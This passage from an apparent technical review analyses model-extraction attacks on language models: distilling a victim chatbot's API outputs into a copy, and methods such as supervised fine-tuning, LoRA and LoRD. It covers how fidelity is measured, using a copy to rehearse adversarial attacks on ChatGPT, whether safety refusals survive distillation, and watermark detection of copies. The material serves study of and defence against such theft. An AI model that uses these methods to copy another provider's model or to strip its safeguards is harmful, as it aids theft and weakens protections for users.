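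Some developers discard most of the responses they record, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did in *s1*. They wanted the simplest way to train a model that reasons at length before it answers. They sent 59,029 questions from 16 sources to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking service and saved its answers and reasoning traces (the written working it returned). They presented s1 as open research rather than as an attack, and published the weights, data and code.

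Muennighoff and colleagues removed failed requests, which left 54,116 examples, and then those with formatting faults, which left 51,581. They kept 384 examples from collections they already trusted. From the rest, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which brought the total to 24,496. They then drew questions from different subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces, until they had 1,000. One of the two Qwen models was the backbone they later fine-tuned, so the training concentrated on problems it could not yet solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the Qwen models' attempts, so its judgements helped to choose the training data, but the reasoning and answers in that data came from Gemini.

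In a mathematics competition, models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, did about 30% worse on average than the model trained on this selection. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selection. The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the 30% gap is large.

Developers also disagree about what to do with wrong answers. Muennighoff and colleagues kept all of their final 1,000 examples, although their grader marked only 53.6% as correct, because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. *SCALE* (2025), which builds training data from the reasoning of the open model QwQ, instead drops every trace whose final answer differs from a reference answer, leaving 800 examples for fine-tuning four backbones. Such strict checking should favour accuracy over fidelity,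 since the student is not trained on the teacher's wrong answers. It also leaves an examiner with less evidence of imitation, because two unrelated models will often give the same right answer but are less likely to make the same odd mistake.

Muennighoff and colleagues removed duplicates and any example that shared a run of eight tokens with their test questions. Without this step, the test may not measure a copy's abilities fairly, because the copy may have memorised the answers. An owner investigating a suspect model instead asks it the logged questions, hoping that it has memorised something.

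### The training objective

Write $x_i$ for a prompt and $y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}, \ldots$ for the tokens of the victim's answer. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log P_\theta\left(y_{i,j} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j}\right)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the victim's next token, after reading the prompt and the victim's earlier tokens $y_{i,<j}$. Training starts from $\theta_0$, the weights of the backbone, and changes them in small steps that reduce $L$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta$, which makes it clear that the finished model is the backbone plus a change.

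Suppose the victim's answer has three tokens, and the backbone gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The negative logarithms of these probabilities add up to about 4.6. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum falls to about 1.6. The formula rewards the model for reproducing the victim's exact words, whether or not the answer is true or well written, so favourite phrases, mistakes and watermark words count as much as the useful content.

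An attacker who could see all of the victim's probabilities could use more of its knowledge. Writing $P_V$ for the victim's probabilities and $v$ for a token in the vocabulary, the attacker would minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_j \sum_v P_V\left(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}\right)\, \log \frac{P_V\left(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}\right)}{P_\theta\left(v \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}\right)}$$

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when each token has the same probability under both models. Liang and colleagues add a second term that compares the probabilities after making them more even, which gives less likely tokens more influence.

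Suppose the victim would begin its advice on a burn with "Cool" 60% of the time, "Run" 30% and "Hold" 10%, and the recorded answer begins with "Cool". One student matches all three probabilities. Another gives "Cool" 60% and "Butter" 40%. On this token, the first objective gives both students the same loss of 0.51, but the second penalises the student that gives "Butter" 40%. With enough recorded answers to the same question, the first objective would also distinguish the students, because "Run" and "Hold" would appear in the data. An attacker who asks each question only once doesn't get that information.

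Most services don't return these probabilities. When Liang and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of their commercial victims that did, and it gave them for at most five candidate tokens.

Pang and colleagues also set a cutoff of 1,024 tokens. A limit like this excludes the end of any longer example from training. If the victim ends its longest answers with a characteristic warning, for instance, the imitation model might never learn it.

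### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Pang and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, for GPT-2 Large (about 774 million weights) and Llama 2 7B (about 6.7 billion). Adam, a common training method, stores two running averages for each weight it trains, or about 13.5 billion additional numbers in memory for Llama 2.

For Mistral 7B they used LoRA, which saves most of this memory. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

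$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times n_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is an $n_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training starts with $A$ random and $B$ zero, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the backbone. Hu and colleagues reasoned that the change needed to adapt a model is simple enough for a small rank to express. In their tests on several language tasks, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

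LoRA trains $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers per matrix instead of $n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, which Pang and colleagues used with $\alpha = 32$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for that matrix, about 0.8% of the number of weights.

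The columns in their table of training settings are easy to misread, so the totals are worth checking. The table lists 774,030,080, then 6,738,415,616, then 41,943,040 trainable parameters. The middle figure is the full size of Llama 2 7B. The last belongs to Mistral, as a short calculation confirms. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices, and at rank 16 those seven need 1,310,720 trainable numbers between them:

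$$32 \times 1{,}310{,}720 = 41{,}943{,}040$$

The same calculation for Llama 2 7B gives 39,976,960, which doesn't match. So LoRA trained about 42 million parameters for Mistral, or about 0.6% of the model. The exact match for Mistral implies that Pang and colleagues applied LoRA to all seven matrices in each layer. Hu and colleagues had limited their experiments to the attention matrices.

LoRA also needs less hardware. Pang and colleagues trained Mistral on two workstation cards, while Llama 2, a slightly smaller model, took a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

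Someone who only reads the finished model's answers probably can't tell which method its maker used. The maker can add $BA$ into the original matrices before deployment, and the result has the same size and structure as the backbone. If an examiner has the finished model's weights, guesses the backbone correctly and subtracts its weights, the difference in each matrix will have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors. That would be strong evidence of the backbone and the training method, but it would not show where the training data came from, because a legitimate model trained with LoRA on the same backbone would show the same pattern.

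Pang and colleagues found that imitation models picked up the watermark whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. We can't tell from their experiments which method passes on more of it, because they used LoRA only on Mistral and did not also fully fine-tune that model. To measure the effect of LoRA, a researcher would have to train one backbone both ways on the same answers, with a suitable learning rate for each method.

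The number of passes through the data also affects the traces. Pang and colleagues found that the average watermark score of their GPT-2 and Llama 2 imitations kept rising with further passes. GPT-2's answers improved too, but more slowly than its watermark score. Llama 2's answers stopped improving, so the later passes made it easier to identify without making it a better copy. Researchers reporting how well a defence works should therefore state the number of passes and ideally test the model at the point where an attacker would have stopped.

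### Locality Reinforced Distillation

Liang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning is the wrong way to copy a modern chatbot. Such a model usually goes through a further training stage called alignment, where people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer then trains the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely than the others. Supervised fine-tuning on the victim's text only raises the probability of the recorded answer, without showing the student a worse answer to avoid.

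An attacker doesn't have the human comparisons, so Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) creates substitutes for them. The attacker queries the victim once for each prompt and stores the answer $y_{\text{vic}}$. The first round of training treats that answer as the good example and one of the student's own answers as the bad one. In each later round, the student from the previous round, with weights $\theta_{t-1}$, writes two answers to the same prompt. The method then measures how much the latest training changed the probability of each answer $y$:

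$$\Delta(y) = \log P_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\theta_{t-1}}(y \mid x)$$

Because the training has been pushing the student towards the victim's answer, the method assumes that the answer with the larger $\Delta$ lies closer to what the victim would write. That answer becomes the good example $y^+$, and the other becomes the bad one $y^-$. If even the better candidate has a low probability that has also fallen by more than a set amount, the victim's stored answer takes its place. The student then trains to minimise

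$$\log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)} + \operatorname{clip}\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_\theta(y_{\text{vic}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The first part makes the good example more likely relative to the bad one. The second does the same for the victim's answer, and the clip function limits how large this part can get. Without the second part, training would mostly reward the student's own guesses, and when Liang and colleagues tested this, the training did not converge. They ran 512 rounds with the same stored answers, so the extra training needed no new queries.

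They also tried asking the victim directly which of two answers was better. This requires new queries whenever the student writes new answers, and the judgements were unreliable. Although the order of the answers was random, the victim picked the first in only 84 of 255 comparisons. The resulting copies were worse than those made with LoRD.

There are two arguments for LoRD. The first is that it resembles alignment, since both widen the gap between good and bad answers. The second is that a student trained only on a few recorded answers may memorise them, whereas one that also trains on its own answers explores other ways of saying the same thing. The second argument seems stronger, because an attacker wants a model that behaves like the victim, and it doesn't obviously matter whether the two were trained in similar ways. Liang and colleagues themselves argue that supervised fine-tuning,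 matching probabilities and LoRD would all lead to the victim's behaviour if the attacker had enough data and could reduce the loss to its theoretical limit.

In the experiments, LoRD usually beat supervised fine-tuning on translation and question answering, but made no clear difference in summarisation. It sometimes did worse with backbones of under a billion weights, whose own answers may be too poor to learn from. All the victims had gone through alignment. Testing whether this explains LoRD's advantage would require attacking the same victim with both methods before and after alignment.

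### Evaluating the copy

Pang and colleagues compared their imitation models' answers with answers written by people, using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference. These scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the victim, so an imitation model scores lower when it repeats one of the victim's mistakes.

Liang and colleagues divide the copy's score on a task by the victim's score, and also by the backbone's score before fine-tuning. The second ratio is valuable because the copy's final score alone doesn't show how much the attack added. They call the first ratio "fidelity", but it doesn't measure how often the two models agree. Suppose the victim answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the copy answers 76 correctly, giving a ratio of 0.95. If the two models made their mistakes on entirely different questions, they would both be right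 on only 56 and would disagree on the other 44.

An evaluation can also attribute gains to the teacher that came from elsewhere. When s1 is about to stop reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues can block the end marker and add the word "Wait", which makes the model continue and sometimes correct itself. On the 30 competition problems, the Qwen backbone solved 8, the fine-tuned model 15, and the fine-tuned model with this technique 17. The increase from 15 to 17 required no additional data from Gemini. Judging how much a model gained from its teacher therefore requires the score of the untouched backbone, with both models run using the same answering techniques. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates would cost a few tens of dollars.

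## How close an imitation model comes to its victim

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two measures of an imitation's success, accuracy and fidelity. Which one matters depends on the attacker's motive. If the motive is theft, as with a rival selling an assistant, the imitation needs to be accurate, meaning that it gives right answers. Reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a private copy for rehearsing attacks on the victim, requires fidelity, because the copy must fail where the victim fails.

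### Accuracy, fidelity and gain over the backbone

Write $M_I(x)$ for the imitation's answer to a question $x$, $M_V(x)$ for the victim's answer and $y$ for the correct one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[M_I(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[M_I(x) = M_V(x)]$$

Suppose a victim answers ten questions and gets the last two wrong. Two copies take the same test.

| Model | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–8 | Questions 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
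|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | right | right | wrong | 80% | |
| Copy A | right | right | wrong, with the victim's answers | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |

The copies are equally accurate, but only copy A shares the victim's mistakes. If copy A had given different wrong answers to questions 9 and 10, its fidelity would have been 80%. Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim is wrong, because a copy that matches the victim's answer is also wrong.

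Accurate models agree on many questions even without copying. When each question has one right answer, a victim with accuracy $a_V$ and an imitation with accuracy $a_I$ must agree on at least a fraction $a_V + a_I - 1$ of the questions. That is 60% if both are 80% accurate, and 94% if both are 97% accurate. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the accuracies of both models.

Fidelity also depends on the questions asked, since a copy may match its victim on everyday requests but differ on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues reserve "functionally equivalent" for a copy that agrees with the victim on every possible input, and they argue that training on the victim's answers is a poor way to produce one. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the victim's whole training set and all its training settings, yet the best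 copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%.

Neither measure takes account of the backbone's own score. A simple way to include it is to ask what share of the gap between backbone and victim the imitation closed. With $s_O$, $s_I$ and $s_V$ for the scores of backbone, imitation and victim, that share is

$$g = \frac{s_I - s_O}{s_V - s_O}$$

Liang and colleagues scored Czech-to-English translations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a translation with that of a reference. The victim, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored 0.957, and the imitation scored 0.906, or 95% of the victim's score. But the backbone, Llama 3 8B, had already scored 0.868, or 91%, before it was trained to imitate the victim, so the training closed 43% of the gap between backbone and victim.

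### Copying a single task

The best-known fidelity figure for a copy of ChatGPT comes from *Model Leeching*, by Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023). They sent GPT-3.5-turbo about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about accompanying paragraphs that Krishna and colleagues had also used. The prompt told the model to answer in the paragraph's exact words, add the sentence they came from, and reply "UNSURE" if it could not tell. The queries took 48 hours and cost $50. After discarding failed requests and faulty replies, the researchers had 83,335 usable examples. They trained six small backbones on 76,130 of these and kept the other 7,205 for evaluation.

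The best copy, built on RoBERTa-large, was about as accurate as ChatGPT on SQuAD, giving an exactly correct answer 75% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT. But its answers matched ChatGPT's exactly only 73% of the time. Some of the mismatches are trivial, because exact match counts "the worst drought" and "the worst drought in one hundred years" as different answers. Measured by word overlap, which gives credit for partial matches, the similarity was 87%.

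Most of the copy's 73% agreement with ChatGPT comes from both models being competent at answering questions about the same paragraph. Birch and colleagues also trained each backbone on SQuAD's human-written answers, and these baselines were at most 10.49% less similar to ChatGPT. If that figure means percentage points, a RoBERTa model trained without any of ChatGPT's answers would still have matched ChatGPT at least 62% of the time.

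They then used the copy to prepare an attack on ChatGPT. An existing attack adds a misleading sentence to a paragraph to make a model pick the wrong answer. Choosing the sentences that worked best on the copy raised the attack's success rate against ChatGPT by 11%. This suggests that the copy shared some of ChatGPT's weaknesses, though weaknesses common to most question-answering models would have the same effect. Testing ChatGPT with sentences chosen using the human-trained baseline instead would help to distinguish the two explanations.

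*On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used more comparison models. The victim was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which received 2,000 queries for writing Python from a description, 10,000 for translating Java into C#, and 8,000 for summarising code in a sentence. The table gives the results for CodeT5, the stronger of the two backbones, which has 220 million weights. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure resemblance to a reference solution or summary.

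| Task | Victim | Imitation | CodeT5 trained on public data | CodeT5 trained on the test collection's own training data | CodeT5 untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | 27.51 | 24.84 | 11.53 | 24.21 | 1.40 |
| Java to C# | 69.15 | 72.19 | 27.21 | 84.30 | 4.38 |
| Summarising | 12.90 | 17.72 | 17.25 | 18.95 | 3.84 |

Almost any relevant training would have raised the untouched backbone's score, because CodeT5 had not yet been trained for these tasks. The very large gain over it is therefore less informative than the gain over the public data column, where the same backbone was trained on the same inputs with existing answers instead of the victim's. Training on the victim's answers scored 13 points higher than that for writing Python, 45 points higher for translation and half a point higher for summarising.

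The imitation beat its victim on two of the three tasks, summarising and translation. In summarising, the reason is the scoring. For one function the reference summary was "Patch a resource", and the victim wrote a full sentence describing each step, which scores badly even if it is accurate. In translation, the filtering may have helped. Li, Wang and colleagues discarded any code that a parser rejected, about a fifth of the victim's answers when the prompts included worked examples, so the imitation learned from better-than-average answers. Without the worked examples, the imitation scored 36.31 in translation instead of 72.19. All these figures are accuracy only in a loose sense, and they do not show how often the imitation's code matched the victim's.

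Liang and colleagues used Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) to copy GPT-3.5-turbo from far fewer answers. BLEU-4 is a version of the BLEU score, and PIQA is a test of common sense about everyday objects.

| Test | Answers from the victim | Victim | Backbone | Supervised fine-tuning | LoRD | Gap closed by LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 69% |
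| German to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 72% |
| Finnish to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 66% |
| PIQA, accuracy | 64 | 0.828 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 79% |

Sixteen sentences are too few to learn Czech from, so Llama 3 must have already known most of what it needed. The victim's answers probably taught it to produce a clean translation and stop. Sixteen translations by a person might have worked nearly as well, which would be easy to test by training on them. The remaining gap on these tests is 4 to 7 percentage points, larger than the 0 to 3 points that Liang and colleagues give for translation and question answering in their introduction.

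Their results on another test, TruthfulQA, deserve little weight. The victim scored 0.414 and the backbone 0.391, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Their other scores on this test are also consistent with every correct answer having the same label, which would let a model get full marks by always choosing that label.

### The "False Promise" study

Copying a model's ability at one task is much less ambitious than copying a whole chatbot. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and came to doubt it.

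"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used three backbones: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The data for broad imitation consisted of ChatGPT answers that other people had already posted or published, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from HC3 and 10,000 from chat servers with a ChatGPT bot. Training runs used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data. For narrow imitation, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

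About 70 paid raters compared the broad imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4 gave similar ratings when asked to judge in the same way. Gudibande and colleagues write that this quality surprised them at first. However, the ratings stopped improving as the amount of imitation data grew.

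Tests with known answers gave very different results. The researchers used Natural Questions, a collection of exam questions called MMLU, and a set of programming problems called HumanEval. The broad imitations scored no better than their backbones on any of these tests, and worse on some. The scores on Natural Questions were as follows.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (backbone) | 17 | 20 |
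| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow imitation built on the 13B model closed 64% of the gap with a small amount of targeted data, while the broad imitation scored lower than the 13B model itself.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the raters' enthusiasm to style. They measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's, using a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a practical ceiling because ChatGPT's own answers vary. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, the imitation model trained on the most data 81%, and ChatGPT on its second try 83%. Imitation training raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain how two machine-learning methods differ,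 using an opening paragraph, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right, while the imitation's is completely wrong. A rater with a few minutes and no knowledge of the subject would have trouble telling them apart. The study also gave raters no programming prompts, because they could not have judged the answers reliably.

Scores did rise steadily as the backbone grew from 1.5 to 13 billion weights, but they hardly rose with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a modest dataset mainly trains it to use knowledge it already has. They therefore advised developers of open models to build better base models instead of imitating closed ones. They also warned that imitation may do harm, because training a model to reproduce answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess.

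The results support the advice more strongly than the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that part of the decline on the tests could come from the change of format, since conversational training prepares a model poorly for terse exam questions. They also list methods they did not try, such as selecting queries more carefully or having the victim grade the student's answers. They used size as a stand-in for the quality of a base model, although better training data can also improve one.

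### What reasoning models changed

The study is partly out of date because its strongest backbone was the first LLaMA. It also predates models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and distilling from such models has worked well on the same kind of task where Gudibande and colleagues saw no progress.

The main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose output DeepSeek used to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models. This distillation was permitted, but an attacker would use the same training step. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen students learned from about 800,000 samples, and DeepSeek reports that they did better than small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that the students outperformed their own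 backbones, and that the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and programming.

These reports show a gain over the backbone, but they are weaker evidence of closeness to the teacher, because o1-mini is not the teacher. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) goes further and states that distilled models have at times surpassed their teachers, but it cites DeepSeek's paper for this and does not measure it.

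DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a better-controlled comparison of two versions of an earlier model, one trained on short reasoning and the other on long reasoning derived from R1. The second did significantly better on a mathematics test and a programming test, but its answers were much longer. Since both versions had extra training, the difference comes from the kind of data and not merely from more training.

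So the claim that imitation cannot improve problem solving no longer holds. This could partly have been predicted from the 2023 study, in which narrow imitation showed that training on answers aimed at a task helps with that task. Reasoning data is aimed at mathematics and code, and there is also more of it. If the 800,000 samples averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would total 800 million tokens, over five times the largest collection that Gudibande and colleagues used.

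Their emphasis on the backbone has held up well. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a Qwen model's score in a mathematics competition by training it on 1,000 examples from Gemini. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the backbone, and the training taught the model to work through problems at length. The same examples would probably have done little for the first LLaMA, though this is an untested guess.

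The finding about facts also seems to hold. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested models on three question sets designed to catch false statements. Models trained by reinforcement learning or on R1's long reasoning made far more false statements than models without such training. The result covers both kinds of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, but it gives no sign that a student learns its teacher's knowledge along with its way of reasoning.

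A possible exception is knowledge that passes through unrelated data, as Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on a benchmark's questions and then trained students on the teachers' answers about other things. On GPQA, a hard science test, a student based on Gemma rose from 29.29% to 35.86%. Those percentages fit a test of 198 questions on which the student went from 58 right answers to 71, and a gain of 13 could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because a small Qwen model also rose from 50.00% to 57.25% on another test.

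The practical conclusion has changed most. Gudibande and colleagues thought that companies with much better base models had little to fear from imitation, but that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy each other's behaviour. Attackers can now download far better backbones than in 2023, so more of them have a base model as good as the victim's. To copy reasoning, however, they also need a service that returns the reasoning and not just the final answer.

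### Whether safety behaviour carries over

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. In experiments, imitating such a chatbot improved the imitation model's safety in some cases and seriously damaged it in others.

Gudibande and colleagues found that the more of ChatGPT's answers they trained an imitation on, the less toxic its replies became on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, because it had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to prompts from two safety collections. On one, the average toxicity score fell from 14.20 to 8.31 with supervised fine-tuning and to 6.45 with LoRD. On the other, it fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with supervised fine-tuning and to 3.55 with LoRD, although LoRD slightly raised the score for profanity. The paper does not report the victim's scores, so the results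 show that the imitation improved on its backbone but not how close it came to the victim.

Two other studies measured this damage. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three open models safer by fine-tuning them on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful or manipulative prompts in ten languages. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied the medical model Meditron-7B using 25,000 of its answers to harmless medical questions. The table gives the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe answer. The two studies used different prompts, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

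| Study | Student | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 3.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| Jahan and Sun | Llama 3 8B | 46% | 86% | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and found that the rises for Gemma and Qwen were not due to chance, though the rise for Llama could be. All three models also got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 percentage points. One cause of the rises seems to be that about a third of the teacher's answers were careful discussions of a sensitive subject rather than plain refusals. When the researchers removed these answers, two of the three models ended up safer than before training. The models may have learned from such answers to engage with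 dangerous requests without learning o1-mini's limits.

Jahan and Sun's training data contained no refusals, so it isn't surprising that the students didn't learn to refuse. Their fall below the backbone's level of safety is more worrying. But the test had only 50 handwritten prompts, and the teacher answered two-thirds of them unsafely, so the students could learn little about safety from it. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless, human-written data weakened a model's safeguards. Jahan and Sun would need to test a Llama model trained on harmless medical answers from another source to show that imitation, rather than fine-tuning in general, made the students less safe.

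The results may conflict because the imitation models started from different kinds of backbone. A raw backbone has few safeguards, so training it on ChatGPT's polite answers can only make it safer. If the developer has already trained the backbone to refuse harmful requests, it can lose that training when it is fine-tuned for another purpose. This explanation fits the studies, since the first LLaMA was raw and the three models of Zhang and colleagues had already been trained to refuse. But none of the studies tested it by training the raw and finished versions of one model on the same answers.

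Results for R1's students are also mixed. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distillation from R1 lowered safety in every test it ran. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) measured a much smaller loss in Chinese, with accuracy at recognising risky content falling from 76.17% to 74.00%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) averaged results over several models distilled from reasoning teachers. It found that, on ordinary prompts, toxicity rose slightly, from 17.72% to 20.28%, and stereotyping doubled, from 4.91% to 10.50%. But the models leaked private information less often, with the rate falling from 96.53% to 49.70% in one setting.

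A more capable teacher does not guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on safety reasoning from several teachers and found that the students' safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. Some behaviors may not transfer at all. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, the teachers refused almost every time a secret trigger appeared, but their students refused about as often as the unmodified base model.

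Developers' own statements are weaker evidence than these measurements. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that DeepSeek describes a safety stage for R1, with 106,000 labelled prompts, and documents none for the distilled students. Outside tests were needed to show how the students behave. OpenAI reported that o1-mini resisted manipulation 59% better than GPT-4o in an internal test, whereas the 3.1% in the table is an outside measurement. Neither figure applies to a copy of o1-mini. Checking a developer's claim that an imitation has lost its victim's safeguards requires giving the same prompts to the victim, the imitation and the untouched backbone.

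## Building a legitimate model for comparison

A suspect model can resemble the victim without being a copy of it. The two may give similar answers because they started from the same backbone, their developers used the same public data, or they do the same job. To measure how much resemblance these factors produce on their own, an examiner needs a comparison model, or control, that shares them with the suspect but did not learn from the victim's outputs.

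Each of these causes can have a large effect. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a finding that the open backbone Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem from the mathematics test set MATH-500, reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. Two unrelated products built on that backbone could both have memorised these problems. The same paper describes a search of the training data of OLMo-2, another open model, for word sequences from the middle of MATH-500 problems. The search found a 15-word sequence for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to test, and a 25-word sequence for 77 of 219. Models with different backbones can therefore share memorised text too. Models that do the same job can also give the same answers. Those that Birch and colleagues trained on human answers probably matched ChatGPT's answers more than 60% of the time.

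Similar style should be interpreted with the same caution. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models guess who wrote a passage. Fable 5.2 correctly identifies text from some companies' earlier models but attributes text from their newest releases to Claude or GPT. Training on answers from Claude or GPT could cause this change, and the paper connects it with reports of distillation. But a company may also change its backbone, human-written data or collected web text between versions, so its earlier models are a weak control.

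### The definition and the experiment in ModelShield

Pang and colleagues compare their imitations with a model they label $M_L$, for "legitimate". But $M_L$ was trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's unwatermarked answers to the same questions, so it doesn't meet their own definition of a legitimate model and is instead an unwatermarked control.

The backbone, the questions and the victim are the same on both sides of this comparison, so it isolates the effect of the watermark and is a good control for the paper's main claim, that imitations pick up the watermark. The victim chooses its own watermark words, and it might choose words it uses often anyway. Any model trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers could then use many of them, even if those answers had no watermark. A control trained on human answers could not have ruled out this explanation, but the test never flagged $M_L$ in ten repetitions, which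 makes the explanation unlikely.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of using the victim's outputs. If an attacker collected all its training data from the victim before the owner switched on the watermark, the resulting model would be like $M_L$, and the test would come back negative. Pang and colleagues count a negative result for $M_L$ as correct, which it is if the aim is to detect training on watermarked text, but it is a false negative if the aim is to detect copying.

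The experiment also leaves out fine-tuned models that never learned from GPT-3.5-turbo, so it gives no false-alarm rate for them. They would probably score lower than $M_L$, since they have less in common with the victim, but short answers could raise their scores. The watermark score is the length of the watermark words in an answer divided by the length of the whole answer, so a ten-token answer with a single one-token watermark word would score 0.1, close to the paper's threshold of 0.11. A model trained on terse human answers might produce many answers like that. Among the human answers in HC3, the highest-scoring 1% averaged 0.0993. That figure overstates the risk of false alarms, because Pang and colleagues counted words from all the victim's lists together for human text, whereas for a suspect they count only the words recorded for the question being answered.

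They used HC3's human answers to help set the threshold, and could easily have trained a control on them too.

### Controls in other watermarking papers

He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, replace common adjectives in the victim's output with less common synonyms, such as "outstanding" for "great". They compare the resulting imitations with a control model labelled "w/o watermark". A caption attributes the control's sample translation to an extracted model. This suggests that the control learned from the victim's unmarked answers, as in ModelShield, but the paper does not state this directly.

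Another of their experiments does include a legitimate model. They took German sentences with human translations and replaced a growing share of the translations with the victim's watermarked ones. The model trained with no replacements is the legitimate one, since it learned only from human translations. They could identify the imitation once 10% of the translations came from the victim. This design shows how much copying is necessary for detection, but it cannot separate the effect of the watermark from the effect of training on the victim's outputs, because both increase together.

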